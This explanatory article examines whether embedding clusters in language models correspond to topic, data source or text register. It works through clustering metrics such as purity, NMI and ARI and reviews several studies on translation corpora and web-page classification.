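# What clusters inside language models correspond to: topic, data source or text register

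## Topic, source and register, and how a cluster is compared with them

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, and similar texts tend to get similar vectors. Researchers can feed those vectors to an algorithm that sorts the texts into groups, called clusters, without seeing any labels. The clusters often look sensible to a human reader, with legal prose in one and film dialogue in another, but it is harder to tell which property of the texts brought them together.

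A cluster that consists almost entirely of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, could reflect topic, source, register or a mixture of them. The texts are about medicine. They come from a single database, so they share whatever formatting the collection process left behind. They are also abstracts, which are short, impersonal and dense with results in any science. Labeling the cluster "biomedical" doesn't settle which explanation is right. To decide, a researcher would need to know whether other texts, such as an astrophysics abstract or a patient's forum post about dialysis, fall in the same cluster.

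Whether clusters correspond to topic, source or register matters in practice because developers of language models often set the proportions of their training data group by group. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that a better method of choosing the proportions cannot recover distinctions lost in the grouping.

### Topic, source, register and the word "domain"

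A text's topic is what it is about. Topics come at any level of detail, from sports or politics down to football or tennis (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015, *What's in a Domain?*). A text's source, or provenance, is the dataset, website or collection that supplied it.

Register is the kind of text, shaped by its situation and purpose. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) uses the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad's definition of a register as a language "variety associated with a particular situation of use". The situation defines the register, and a reader recognises it by its linguistic features. Conversation contains many questions and personal pronouns because people are addressing one another, whether they are discussing a bicycle or a bank loan.

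Register is not sharply separated from genre or topic. Argamon finds that computational researchers often use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably and accept whatever labels a corpus supplies. Some linguists separate the terms, and look for register in vocabulary and grammar but for genre in how a whole text develops. Systemic functional linguistics, a school that studies language through its social uses, describes register by three variables: field, tenor and mode. Tenor concerns the relation between speaker and audience, and mode concerns the channel and organisation of the text. Field is the type and domain of the discourse, which includes much of what most people would call topic. Computational work usually separates style from topic by features, counting function words, parts of speech and sentence length as style, and content words as topic.

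Papers on language models use the word "domain" for topic, source and register alike. Machine translation papers usually define a domain by its source. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, write that a domain "is defined by a corpus from a specific source", and add that domains may differ in topic, genre, style or formality. Three of their five domains have names that sound like topics (law, medicine, IT), one is the Koran, and one is film and television subtitles, which can be about anything. The average sentence has 25.3 words in the law corpus, 12.9 in the medical corpus and 8.2 in the subtitles. A cluster that separated law from subtitles could therefore reflect either subject matter or sentence length, and calling it a domain cluster would not distinguish between them.

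Other authors use the word "domain" differently. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, call any partition of a dataset a set of domains. They build one partition by topic and another by format, which is close to register. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, object that even a plain label such as "medical text" can cover both research papers and conversations between doctors and patients. Xu and colleagues treat a domain as one cell in a partition that somebody chose, rather than as an intrinsic attribute of a text.

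Topic, source and register are hard to tell apart in many corpora because they do not vary independently. The builders of the best-known open training corpora chose sources for their content. The Pile, for example, combines named collections such as arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, and RedPajama follows a similar plan. With few exceptions, a Pile document from PubMed Central is a biomedical research article, so its source is confounded with its topic and register. By contrast, Xu and colleagues note that Pile-CC, the web-crawled part of the Pile, mixes topics, genres and levels of quality under a single source name.

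Confounding can hide the cause of large effects. Koehn and Knowles trained a neural translation system on the medical corpus and measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The system scored 39.4 on medical text and 3.9 on legal text. The design cannot separate the effects of legal vocabulary, the long sentences of legislation and the peculiarities of one particular corpus. Van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz (2015), in *Translation Model Adaptation Using Genre-Revealing Text Features*, observe that most methods for adapting translation systems nevertheless rely on provenance or on manual labels for parts of a corpus.

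In *What's in a Domain?*, van der Wees and colleagues built a test set to separate the effects of topic and genre. They collected Arabic news articles and reader comments from the web, all with English translations, in five topics: culture, economy, health, politics and security. Each article supplied roughly equal amounts of news text and comments, so both genres had the same spread of topics. Both also came from the same websites, which held source roughly constant. The researchers balanced the training data as far as they could. The translation system scored 19.9 BLEU on the articles and 16.0 on the comments, a gap of 3.9, while the average gap between topics was 0.6.

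That is good evidence that genre mattered more than topic for this system, though the small average effect of topic hides differences between topics within each genre. Among the comments, scores ran from 13.6 for politics to 17.7 for health, while among the articles politics scored highest, at 21.3. Averaging over genres partly cancels these differences. Topic was also controlled less tightly than it appears, because commenters drift off the subject. Under an article about industrial zones in Yemen, one reader wrote about independence and occupation. Still, because the study had text for every combination of topic and genre, it could reach a conclusion that the five-corpus design could not.

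### What goes into a cluster

A language model has a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. Aharoni and Goldberg average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a sentence to get a single vector for it. A vector that represents a whole sentence or document is called an embedding, and some models exist only to produce embeddings.

A text's loss measures how badly the model predicts it, and the per-example gradient records how a small change in each of the model's weights would change that loss. Two texts with similar gradients would push the model in similar directions if it trained on them, even if they were about different things. Because a gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, researchers normally compress it before clustering. They can also cluster texts by loss, since a text's losses at many points in training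 form a curve, and an algorithm can group curves like any other vectors. Xu and colleagues stress that human labels and outside embeddings exist independently of the model being trained, while gradients come from that model or a close stand-in for it.

The clustering algorithms themselves are fairly simple. The most common is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector $x_i$ to the nearest centre, moves each centre $\mu_j$ to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle. In doing so it tries to make the total squared distance small:

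$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

The result can depend on where the centres start, so users often run the method several times. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, also notes that the method suits round clusters but does poorly on long or irregular ones, and that distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions. A common remedy for the problem with dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

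A Gaussian mixture model gives each cluster a spread and a shape as well as a centre. It treats the data as draws from k bell-shaped clouds and computes the probability that each vector came from each cloud. Aharoni and Goldberg chose it for these soft assignments because a sentence may belong partly to several domains. K-means is the special case in which all the clouds are small, round and of equal size.

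Spectral clustering treats the texts as a network in which more similar pairs have stronger links. It uses the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix to place each text in a low-dimensional space, then usually runs k-means there. With two clusters, it approximates the split that minimizes the similarity between the two groups relative to the similarity within each. It can find curved or stretched groups that k-means would split, and it works best when there are few clusters.

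All three algorithms return groups even when the data have no natural groups, and the user normally decides how many to return. The researcher uses the labels only afterwards, to compare them with the clusters.

### Purity, mutual information and the Rand index

The simplest score is purity. For each cluster, count the items that carry its most common label, add up the counts and divide by the number of items. With clusters $\omega_k$, label classes $c_j$ and N items, Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the formula as

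$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

Purity cannot fall below the share of the largest class. In a corpus that is 90% medical, any clustering has a topic purity of at least 0.90.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the cluster of an item reveals about its label. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a grouping, and mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowledge of the clusters Ω reduces the uncertainty about the labels C. The usual version divides by the average of the two entropies, so that a perfect match scores 1:

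$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(\Omega;C)}{[H(\Omega)+H(C)]/2}$$

The Rand index (RI) looks at pairs of items. It is the share of pairs on which clusters and labels agree, either because both put the two items together or because both keep them apart. Two unrelated groupings agree on many pairs by luck, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement to expect from random groupings, E[RI], and rescales:

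$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

A score of 0 then means chance agreement, and negative values mean slightly worse than chance. Scores from different measures can't be compared directly, such as a purity in one study with an NMI in another. For one clustering of 17 documents, Stanford NLP reports a purity of 0.71, an NMI of 0.36 and an unadjusted Rand index of 0.68.

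A small invented collection shows how correlated labels affect the scores. It has 100 documents from two websites, A and B, on two topics.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | 40 | 10 |
| Website B | 10 | 40 |

Suppose an algorithm sorts the documents into two clusters by website alone. Source purity is 1.0. Topic purity is still (40 + 40)/100 = 0.80, because 40 of the 50 documents in website A's cluster are medical and 40 of the 50 in website B's cluster are legal.

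Each cell contributes to the mutual information with topic its share of the documents times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to 0.25, the share expected if website and topic were independent. The sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Both entropies are 1 bit, so the NMI is also about 0.28. Of the 4,950 pairs of documents, 1,650 share both a cluster and a topic and 1,700 share neither, so the Rand index is 0.68. The Rand index expected by chance is 0.50, which makes the ARI about 0.35.

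Topic played no part in forming these clusters, but a researcher with only topic labels would see a purity of 0.80, where the floor is 0.50, and an ARI well above zero. They would naturally report that the model's clusters track topic.

If the same two websites each publish 25 documents on each topic, clusters that follow the website still have a source purity of 1.0, but their topic purity drops to 0.50, the floor. Their NMI with topic is 0, and the ARI is about −0.01. If website A instead publishes only medicine and website B only law, clusters that follow source also match topic perfectly. Every score is then 1 for both labels, and no statistic can show which label the algorithm followed.

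Legal texts on the mostly medical site and medical texts on the mostly legal site make it possible to tell whether a cluster follows topic or source. The correlated collection has 20 such documents, the balanced collection has 50, and the extreme case has none. The test requires data in which every combination of topic and source occurs, and it is stronger when the documents are spread more evenly across those combinations.

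Crossing two labels does not control for others. If website A published only abstracts and website B only forum posts, the clusters in the balanced collection might follow register rather than source, and the table above would look the same. Ruling this out would mean crossing register too, which doubles the number of cells to fill. In real corpora some of those cells are nearly empty, because PubMed, for example, does not publish contracts.

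### The number of clusters

Another weakness of purity, unrelated to confounding, is that splitting a cluster can never lower it, because the majority count of the whole cannot exceed the sum of the majority counts of its parts. If every document gets its own cluster, purity is 1.

A purity score means little without the number of clusters, because purity usually rises as clusters are added. Aharoni and Goldberg clustered sentences from the five translation corpora with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Purity rose from 54% with five clusters to 68% with ten and 73% with fifteen, though the vectors were no more informative about the corpora. Purity can also fall, because a new run with more clusters does not simply split the old ones. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it fell from 85% to 83% between ten and fifteen clusters.

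Sources disagree on whether NMI corrects the bias towards too many clusters. Stanford NLP says it does, because the entropy of the clusters grows with their number and enlarges the denominator. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue that the bias remains. They point out that unnormalised mutual information reaches its maximum when each item has its own cluster, even though such clusters contain no information about the labels. They also show that dividing by an average that includes the entropy of the clusters makes the score depend on the algorithm's output in unwanted ways. In their tests on networks with known communities, the traditional measures favoured algorithms that found too many communities.

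The invented collection supports the first point. With 100 one-document clusters, the mutual information with topic is 1 bit and the entropy of the clusters is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the NMI is 2/(1 + 6.64) = 0.26. This is almost as high as the 0.28 for the clusters that followed source in the correlated collection, even though one-document clusters don't group any documents together. The ARI is correctly 0.

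| Documents per cell | Clusters | Topic purity | Topic NMI | Topic ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | one per website | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | one per website | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | one per website | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | one per combination | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | one per document | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Source purity is 1.00 in every row. In the fourth row, the clusters separate both topics and both websites without error, but the NMI is 0.67 and the ARI 0.49 because both scores penalise clusters that are finer than the label. A middling score can therefore mean that the clusters match the label roughly, or that they split it into smaller groups without mixing labels.

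Random groupings also score above zero on NMI on average, because mutual information is never negative and so chance agreement in some groupings can't be cancelled out by others. scikit-learn's rule of thumb is that this distortion is negligible with more than a thousand items and fewer than ten clusters, and that an adjusted score such as ARI is safer otherwise. Jerdee and colleagues prefer a corrected mutual information that subtracts the information needed to describe the table of overlaps and divides by the entropy of the true labels alone. None of these methods corrects for confounding. In the invented collection, the ARI of 0.35 with topic is well above chance, but source produced all of that agreement.

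### Clusters and probes

Probing is a second way to test what a model's vectors contain. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples to predict a property such as register from the vectors. The probe is often just a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If it succeeds on new texts, the vectors carry that information. Clustering is a harder test because the algorithm has no labels to guide it, so the clusters match a property only if that property largely determines the distances between texts.

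Suppose each text has a vector of two numbers, one set by topic (+3 or −3) and one by register (+1 or −1), with all four combinations equally common. If k-means makes two clusters by topic, every text lies at a squared distance of 1 from its centre. If it makes them by register, the squared distance is 9. K-means minimises this distance, so it groups the texts by topic, and the clusters have an NMI of 0 with register. A probe that reads the second number would still identify register every time. Multiplying the second number by four would make k-means group the texts by register instead, but wouldn't change the probe's accuracy.

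So a probe may be able to predict a label that the clusters don't follow. But if a few clusters match a label closely, a probe can usually predict it, because giving each text the majority label of its nearest cluster is already a decent classifier. Something like the two-number example seems to occur in real models. Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model to classify web pages by format, but when they ran k-means on embeddings from the same model, the clusters mostly followed topic. The comparison with probing is loose because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and may strengthen a distinction that was faint before.

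When Aharoni and Goldberg sorted GPT-2's sentence vectors into five clusters, purity was 70% with PCA and 38% without it. PCA only discards directions, so any weighted sum that separates the corpora in the compressed vectors has an equivalent in the full ones. The full vectors therefore held at least as much information about the corpora, but clustering recovered much less of it.

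## Sentences from five corpora in BERT and GPT-2

The GPT-2 figures come from a 2020 experiment in which Aharoni and Goldberg tested whether pretrained language models group sentences by domain without being given domain labels. They expected the models to do so because texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts, and the models learn from context. The models are small and old by today's standards, but later researchers still build on the experiment.

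The data were 2,000 distinct English sentences from each of the five translation corpora: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, Koran translations, and manuals and interface text from open-source software. Using distinct sentences matters because these corpora contain many repeats. When Aharoni and Goldberg allowed only one translation per sentence in the training data for a later experiment, the Koran corpus shrank from 533,128 sentence pairs to 17,982.

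They compared two families of model. Masked language models, such as Google's BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, learn by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2 and XLNet, predict tokens in sequence, and in GPT-2 each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. The researchers fitted Gaussian mixtures with 5, 10 and 15 clusters to the averaged sentence vectors, both in full and after PCA reduced them to 50 dimensions.

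### Purity by model

The two main baselines were the average of a sentence's word2vec vectors and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method that describes each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. All figures in the table are purities in per cent, and PCA does not apply to LDA.

| Model | 5 clusters, PCA | 10 clusters, PCA | 15 clusters, PCA | 5 clusters, no PCA |
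|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66 | 88.02 | 88.37 | 85.74 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.61 | 89.04 | 89.94 | 69.88 |
| GPT-2 | 70.30 | 84.76 | 82.56 | 37.82 |
| XLNet | 55.72 | 68.17 | 72.65 | 30.36 |
| word2vec | 53.65 | 68.14 | 73.44 | 45.93 |
| LDA | 24.31 | 26.73 | 30.79 | n/a |

BERT-base had the best score with five clusters, and RoBERTa-large had the best with fifteen. The starting point affected some models' scores. With five clusters, the reported spread over five runs was 0.24 for BERT-base but more than 6 for BERT-large and DistilBERT, so small differences between those models mean little.

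Aharoni and Goldberg also assign sentences to clusters uniformly at random as a baseline, and report purities of 15.08%, 16.77% and 17.78%. These values are impossible, because purity cannot fall below the share of the largest class, which is 20% here. Random assignment of 10,000 sentences should give about 21% with five clusters and 22% with fifteen, because one corpus will be slightly more common in each cluster by chance. The published figures must come from a different calculation or an error. LDA's 24% is hardly better than the 21% expected by chance, but LDA learned only from this small collection, while the language models had already trained on far more text.

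The word2vec result is a better measure of what vocabulary alone can do. Averaged word2vec vectors ignore word order and context, yet fifteen clusters of them reached 73% with PCA and 76% without it. The words in a sentence are therefore enough to produce much of the match between clusters and corpora. BERT improves the match considerably, especially with only five clusters.

### The effect of PCA on GPT-2

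GPT-2 scored low without PCA partly because Aharoni and Goldberg gave each cluster a full covariance matrix, which describes how every pair of dimensions varies together. A GPT-2 vector has 768 entries, so each matrix contains 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 separate numbers, which the algorithm must estimate from roughly 2,000 sentences per cluster. When PCA reduces the vectors to 50 dimensions, each matrix contains only 1,275.

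Zheng, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Covariance Estimation for Sparsified Functional Data*, repeated the experiment with the same corpora and models while testing new statistical methods. With five clusters, their GPT-2 purities were almost identical to the earlier ones, at 70.25% with PCA and 37.82% without. They also tried a cruder alternative to PCA, keeping the entries at a few fixed positions in each vector and setting the rest to zero. This gave a GPT-2 purity of 68.85%. Since an arbitrary selection of entries did nearly as well as the directions of greatest variance, purity on the full vectors seems to be low because clusters are being fitted to so many dimensions at once.

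That can't be the full explanation, because BERT-base vectors also have 768 entries and lost only two points without PCA. Something about the shape of GPT-2's vectors makes them harder to fit, and neither paper establishes what. The rerun by Zheng and colleagues confirms the calculation, but it used the same sentences and models, so it can't show whether the result holds for other texts.

Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that the masked models did better because they use the whole sentence to represent each token, while autoregressive models use only the text before it. This is plausible, but the size of the advantage depends on the number of clusters. With PCA, BERT-base's purity was 17 points higher than GPT-2's with five clusters but only 3 points higher with ten. If two of five equal-sized corpora share a cluster, purity cannot exceed 80%, even if the model separates the rest perfectly. GPT-2's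 rise from 70% with five clusters to 85% with ten would fit a model that distinguishes the corpora fairly well but whose largest divisions don't follow corpus boundaries.

### The misplaced sentences

The misplaced sentences are the most useful evidence about what the clusters correspond to. Aharoni and Goldberg examined them for BERT-base with five clusters, where purity was 87.66% and about 1,230 of the 10,000 sentences were in the wrong cluster.

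The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens against 20.5 in the whole collection. Short sentences contain less information, according to the paper, and averaging makes the problem worse. If each token's vector were a signal shared by the whole sentence plus independent noise, the noise in the average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so an average over 11.6 tokens would be about a third noisier than one over 20.5. Real hidden states are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a long legal sentence is easier to place than a line of dialogue.

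Nearly four-fifths of the misplaced sentences went to two clusters. The IT cluster received 597 sentences from other corpora, 340 of which contained numbers. One medical example consists only of three percentages, and a legal one reads "(b) reference number 20 is deleted;". The paper's explanation is that numbers occur in many contexts and so give the model little information. Another possible explanation is that the strings resemble the labels and fragments in software interface files. The paper doesn't report how common numbers are in the whole collection, so it is hard to say how strongly the IT cluster attracted sentences containing them.

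The subtitles cluster contains 372 sentences from other corpora, and 61% of them have a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. The difference would probably be larger if the 40% didn't include the subtitles themselves. The cluster includes the question "What is Avonex?" from the medical corpus and a question from the IT corpus about why somebody chose a program's name. Pronouns and questions are typical of conversation, and for these sentences they affected the clustering more than topic or source did.

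Other sentences fell into the cluster that matched their subject rather than their source. A line in the legal corpus about viruses and virus-like organisms joined the medical cluster, and a subtitle mentioning the International Criminal Court joined the legal one. Another subtitle, "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars", joined the Koran cluster. In some cases a single word seems to have determined the cluster. "Automatic Red-Eye Removal", a feature of photo software, ended up among the medical texts.

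So register and topic can each override source, at least for a short sentence. How often each does so is unclear, because the examples of movement by subject were chosen to illustrate the point and were not counted. Borderline sentences may also be a poor guide to the rest, since a question mark can move a four-word sentence from one cluster to another even if question marks aren't what group thousands of longer sentences.

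Many of the misplaced sentences probably still contain some evidence of which corpus they came from. In a separate experiment, Aharoni and Goldberg fine-tuned DistilBERT to recognise each corpus, using 2,000 sentences from that corpus as positive examples. On held-out sentences, the classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.93 and 0.98. The comparison with clustering is loose because the model and task differ, but the result fits the general pattern that classifiers trained on labels detect distinctions that clustering misses.

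### Why five corpora cannot separate the explanations

Each of the five corpora has its own source and register, and four also have their own topic. The collection does not systematically sample other combinations, such as legal conversation or medical software manuals, so cluster purity alone cannot show whether the clusters follow topic, source or register.

Subtitles have no fixed subject, and Aharoni and Goldberg call them the least topical of the five groups. Even so, the number of errors implies that well over half of the 2,000 subtitles stayed in one cluster. A shared topic is an unlikely reason, which leaves register, source or both. The medical and legal corpora both consist largely of formal documents from European institutions, yet BERT still separated most of their sentences, which suggests that subject matter also contributed. This second comparison is weaker evidence because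 a medicines leaflet and a regulation also differ in layout and phrasing.

Some medical sentences fell in the legal cluster. One was about a measure that a European Commission regulation would introduce, and another gave the dates on which a marketing authorisation had been renewed. These sentences have both the subject and the style of administrative law, so either could explain why they are in that cluster.

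The distances between clusters have the same problem. In a two-dimensional plot of BERT's vectors, the medical, legal and IT clusters lie close together, with the Koran and subtitles further off. Translation quality follows a similar pattern. A system that Aharoni and Goldberg trained on medical text scored 18.3 BLEU on law and 11.4 on IT, but 4.3 on subtitles and 1.9 on the Koran. Across all pairs of corpora, the similarity of the cluster centres correlated with BLEU at 0.81. That figure probably overstates the relation between different corpora, because it includes the five cases where a system was tested on its own corpus, with similarity fixed at 1. In any case, similar vocabulary, sentence length or style could place two corpora close together in BERT's space and also help a system trained on one translate the other.

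### Sentences and whole documents in translation models

A year later, Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021), in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, asked the same question about models trained only to translate. They trained English-to-Estonian and German-to-English systems on a mixture of four corpora, without labels showing which corpus each sentence came from. The corpora were European Parliament speeches (Europarl), EU legal documents (JRC-Acquis), European Medicines Agency documents and subtitles. They averaged each sentence's hidden states in a middle layer and sorted the sentences into four clusters with k-means. For comparison, they used XLM-R, a masked language model covering about 100 languages.

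They then averaged the sentence vectors within each document and clustered the documents. They assigned each sentence to its document's cluster, so both sets of purities in the table are based on sentence counts. The ranges cover both language pairs and the training, development and test data.

| Model | Sentence clusters | Document clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 66–73% | 98–100% |
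| XLM-R | 44–53% | 70–98% |

With four corpora of about equal size, the lowest possible purity is about 25%. Sentence clusters from the translation model scored clearly above that but matched the corpora only modestly, while document clusters matched them almost perfectly. The perfect score, on the English–Estonian development data, comes from only 111 documents, three of them subtitle files. The training data provide stronger evidence, with purity above 99% on more than 11,000 documents for each language pair.

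Length again influenced the sentence clusters. In both models, one of the four k-means clusters consisted of extremely short sentences, averaging about four tokens. These sentences may have shared other properties, but length is not a topic or a source, and is at most a crude sign of register.

Sentences from JRC-Acquis and Europarl also tended to share clusters, which Del and colleagues attribute to both corpora being legal. But the corpora differ considerably in register, since JRC-Acquis consists of written law and Europarl of speeches. They share the European Union's business and vocabulary. The overlap is therefore some evidence that topic or wording mattered more than register at the level of single sentences, though both corpora come from EU institutions, so their common source could also explain it.

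When the researchers clustered whole documents, the two corpora separated. Del and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Averaging over a document may remove shallow features of style, so that the clusters follow topic. The vocabulary typical of a corpus may also be easier to detect in a longer text.

The second explanation is more convincing. Averaging removes what varies from sentence to sentence and keeps what is constant, and a document's style may be just as constant as its topic. In the German–English training data, a JRC-Acquis document has about 56 sentences on average and a subtitle file about 800. If the variation between sentences were independent, averaging would reduce it more than sevenfold even for JRC-Acquis documents. Very small differences in subject, phrasing or formatting would then be enough to separate the corpora. A near-perfect match between document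 clusters and corpora shows that the corpora differ consistently, but not how much or in what way.

The clusters' development during training also suggests that they reflect vocabulary. The English–Estonian model's sentence clusters matched the corpora slightly better after one pass through the data than after sixty. Del and colleagues suggest that the model learns word statistics early and later moves towards more abstract representations. They leave open whether the clusters reflect topic, style or vocabulary.

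Whether the clusters match the real corpora may not matter much for translation. Fine-tuning the German–English system separately on each document cluster from the translation model gave an average score of 47.2 BLEU, compared with 47.0 for fine-tuning on the real corpora and 46.1 for random groups of the same data.

### Newer decoder models

Most large language models today are decoders, which process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a 2026 paper, compares two ways to turn a text into one vector. Mean pooling, the method used so far, averages the hidden states of all tokens, while last-token pooling keeps only the final one. In a decoder, only the last token's state can draw on the entire text, so the average includes early states computed from almost none of it.

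The choice of pooling method may matter less after a model is fine-tuned on a labelled task. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained classifiers on Llama-3.2-3B, a small decoder from Meta, with several kinds of pooling. Mean pooling scored 0.864 on a five-class task and 0.851 on a fourteen-class task, while last-token pooling scored 0.853 and 0.866. But fine-tuning can adapt the hidden states to either method, so clusters from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may be more sensitive to the choice.

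Aharoni and Goldberg used only the last layer and left open whether another would do better. Tathe (2026), in *LACE*, clustered mean-pooled vectors from all twelve layers of GPT-2, using 600 samples of scientific text, news and dialogue. Purity was high in the early layers, fell to 0.67 in the middle and recovered towards the end. Tathe attributes the early peak to surface vocabulary and the late one to meaning, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The clustering also used a distance threshold instead of a fixed number of clusters, so the number of clusters may have changed from layer to layer and affected purity.

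Larger decoders also carry information about domains. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave questions in mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities to four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. At each layer they measured the spread of the entries in the last token's hidden state, which gave each question a curve across the layers. The curves separated by domain, even when the researchers added questions from other datasets. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, showed no clear pattern.

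The result shows that newer decoders respond differently to these groups of questions, but not that they form better domain clusters than BERT, which would reverse the 2020 ranking. The two experiments measured very different things. The curves reduce each hidden state to a single number, and the separation appears in plots, without a purity score. A last-token state may also reflect how a prompt ends, which can vary with a dataset's format.

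In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to embeddings of texts from the Pile, clustered them with k-means, and measured the clusters' purity against the Pile's named sources. Embeddings from a decoder with 200 million parameters gave the purest clusters, ahead of both BERT and Gecko, a newer embedding model built for search. The clusters were very small, which tends to raise purity for every model, so the models' ranking is more informative than their purity scores.

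The ranking shows that masked models' clusters do not always match the sources more closely than decoders' clusters do. The decoder's design may not be the reason, because Sam and colleagues trained the small decoder on the Pile, while BERT was trained on other data. Del and colleagues' translation models had the same advantage over XLM-R. In both studies, the model whose clusters best matched the sources had been trained on those sources, so familiarity with the data may explain at least as much as the direction in which a model processes text.

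## Web pages grouped by embedding, compared with topic and format labels

Many newer training corpora have no named sources to compare clusters with, because nearly all their text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. To describe such a corpus, Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which labels each page with one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats. Unlike the five translation corpora, a labelled web crawl contains many combinations of topic and format, such as medical news, medical blogs and medical product pages, so researchers can use it to test which of the two a set of clusters matches better.

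Website names would have been impractical labels. In the researchers' 200-billion-token corpus, about 18,500 websites had more than 1,000 pages each, and another 14.7 million had fewer.

### How the pages got their labels

Wettig and colleagues began with existing classifications of the web, including the volunteer-edited directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's ontology. They drafted definitions, had Meta's Llama-3.1-405B classify sample pages, read the results and revised the definitions. They also merged categories that were rare or that the model could not tell apart. Mathematics became part of science and technology, and comment sections joined discussion forums.

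The instructions to the model separate topic from format. A book excerpt about a first date counts as social life, not literature, and a research paper about law does not count as a legal notice. For each page, the model received the web address, the text and five worked examples, and answered with the letter of a category. The researchers shuffled the list of categories every time because language models tend to pick options in certain positions more often.

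Running such a large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to imitate it, one for topic and one for format. They started both from gte-base-en-v1.5, an embedding model with 140 million parameters, and trained them first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. On held-out pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers agreed with it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. These rates measure agreement with Llama, not with human readers. The large model reached that confidence on 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format, so format was somewhat harder for it to judge.

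Across the corpus, topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.10. Some pairs go together, such as documentation and software development, but most occur about as often as they would by chance.

### How well the clusters match topic and format

The researchers then used the gte model without the fine-tuning to turn every page into a vector, and sorted the vectors into 24 clusters with k-means. The clusters had an NMI of about 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format.

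The clusters match topics more closely than formats, and the less even distribution of formats doesn't explain the gap. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the corpus, while the largest topic, entertainment, makes up 8.1%. Based on the published shares, the topic labels have an entropy of about 4.4 bits and the format labels about 3.9. Twenty-four equal clusters would have an entropy of 4.6 bits, and Wettig and colleagues describe theirs as fairly balanced. The NMI of 0.46 for topic therefore corresponds to about 2.1 bits of information, and the NMI of 0.13 for format to about 0.55 bits. Knowing a page's cluster removes nearly half of the uncertainty about its topic but only about a seventh of the uncertainty about its format.

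Topic may account for much of the clusters' 0.13 NMI with format. Clusters that matched the topic labels exactly would have an NMI of 0.10 with format, because the two sets of labels overlap slightly. Narrower subjects can overlap with format much more. For example, WebOrganizer counts cooking recipes as tutorials, so a cluster of recipes would match the tutorial format even if the embedding contained only information about food.

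With 576 clusters, enough for every pair of topic and format, both NMI values stayed within 0.03 of the earlier ones. The finer clusters could still be more informative, because NMI penalises clusters that are finer than the labels. If the 576 clusters were equal in size, they would have an entropy of 9.2 bits. At an unchanged NMI, they would contain about 3.1 bits of information about topic and 0.85 about format, both more than before. But if the clusters had matched the 576 pairs, their NMI with format would have been about 0.66. Making the clusters finer mostly divided the pages by subject in more detail.

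### What the low score for format means

The choice of embedding model probably favoured topic. gte was trained by contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A typical pair is a question and a passage that answers it, or a title and its article. The two texts share a subject but differ in form, so the model learns to place them together anyway. This is useful for a search engine, but it makes the clusters a poor guide to how language models in general organise text. BERT had no such training, and its clusters grouped some medical and software sentences with subtitles, seemingly because they contained questions and personal pronouns.

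Wettig and colleagues clustered only the gte embeddings. Clustering the same labelled pages by the hidden states of an ordinary language model would show how much the contrastive training matters.

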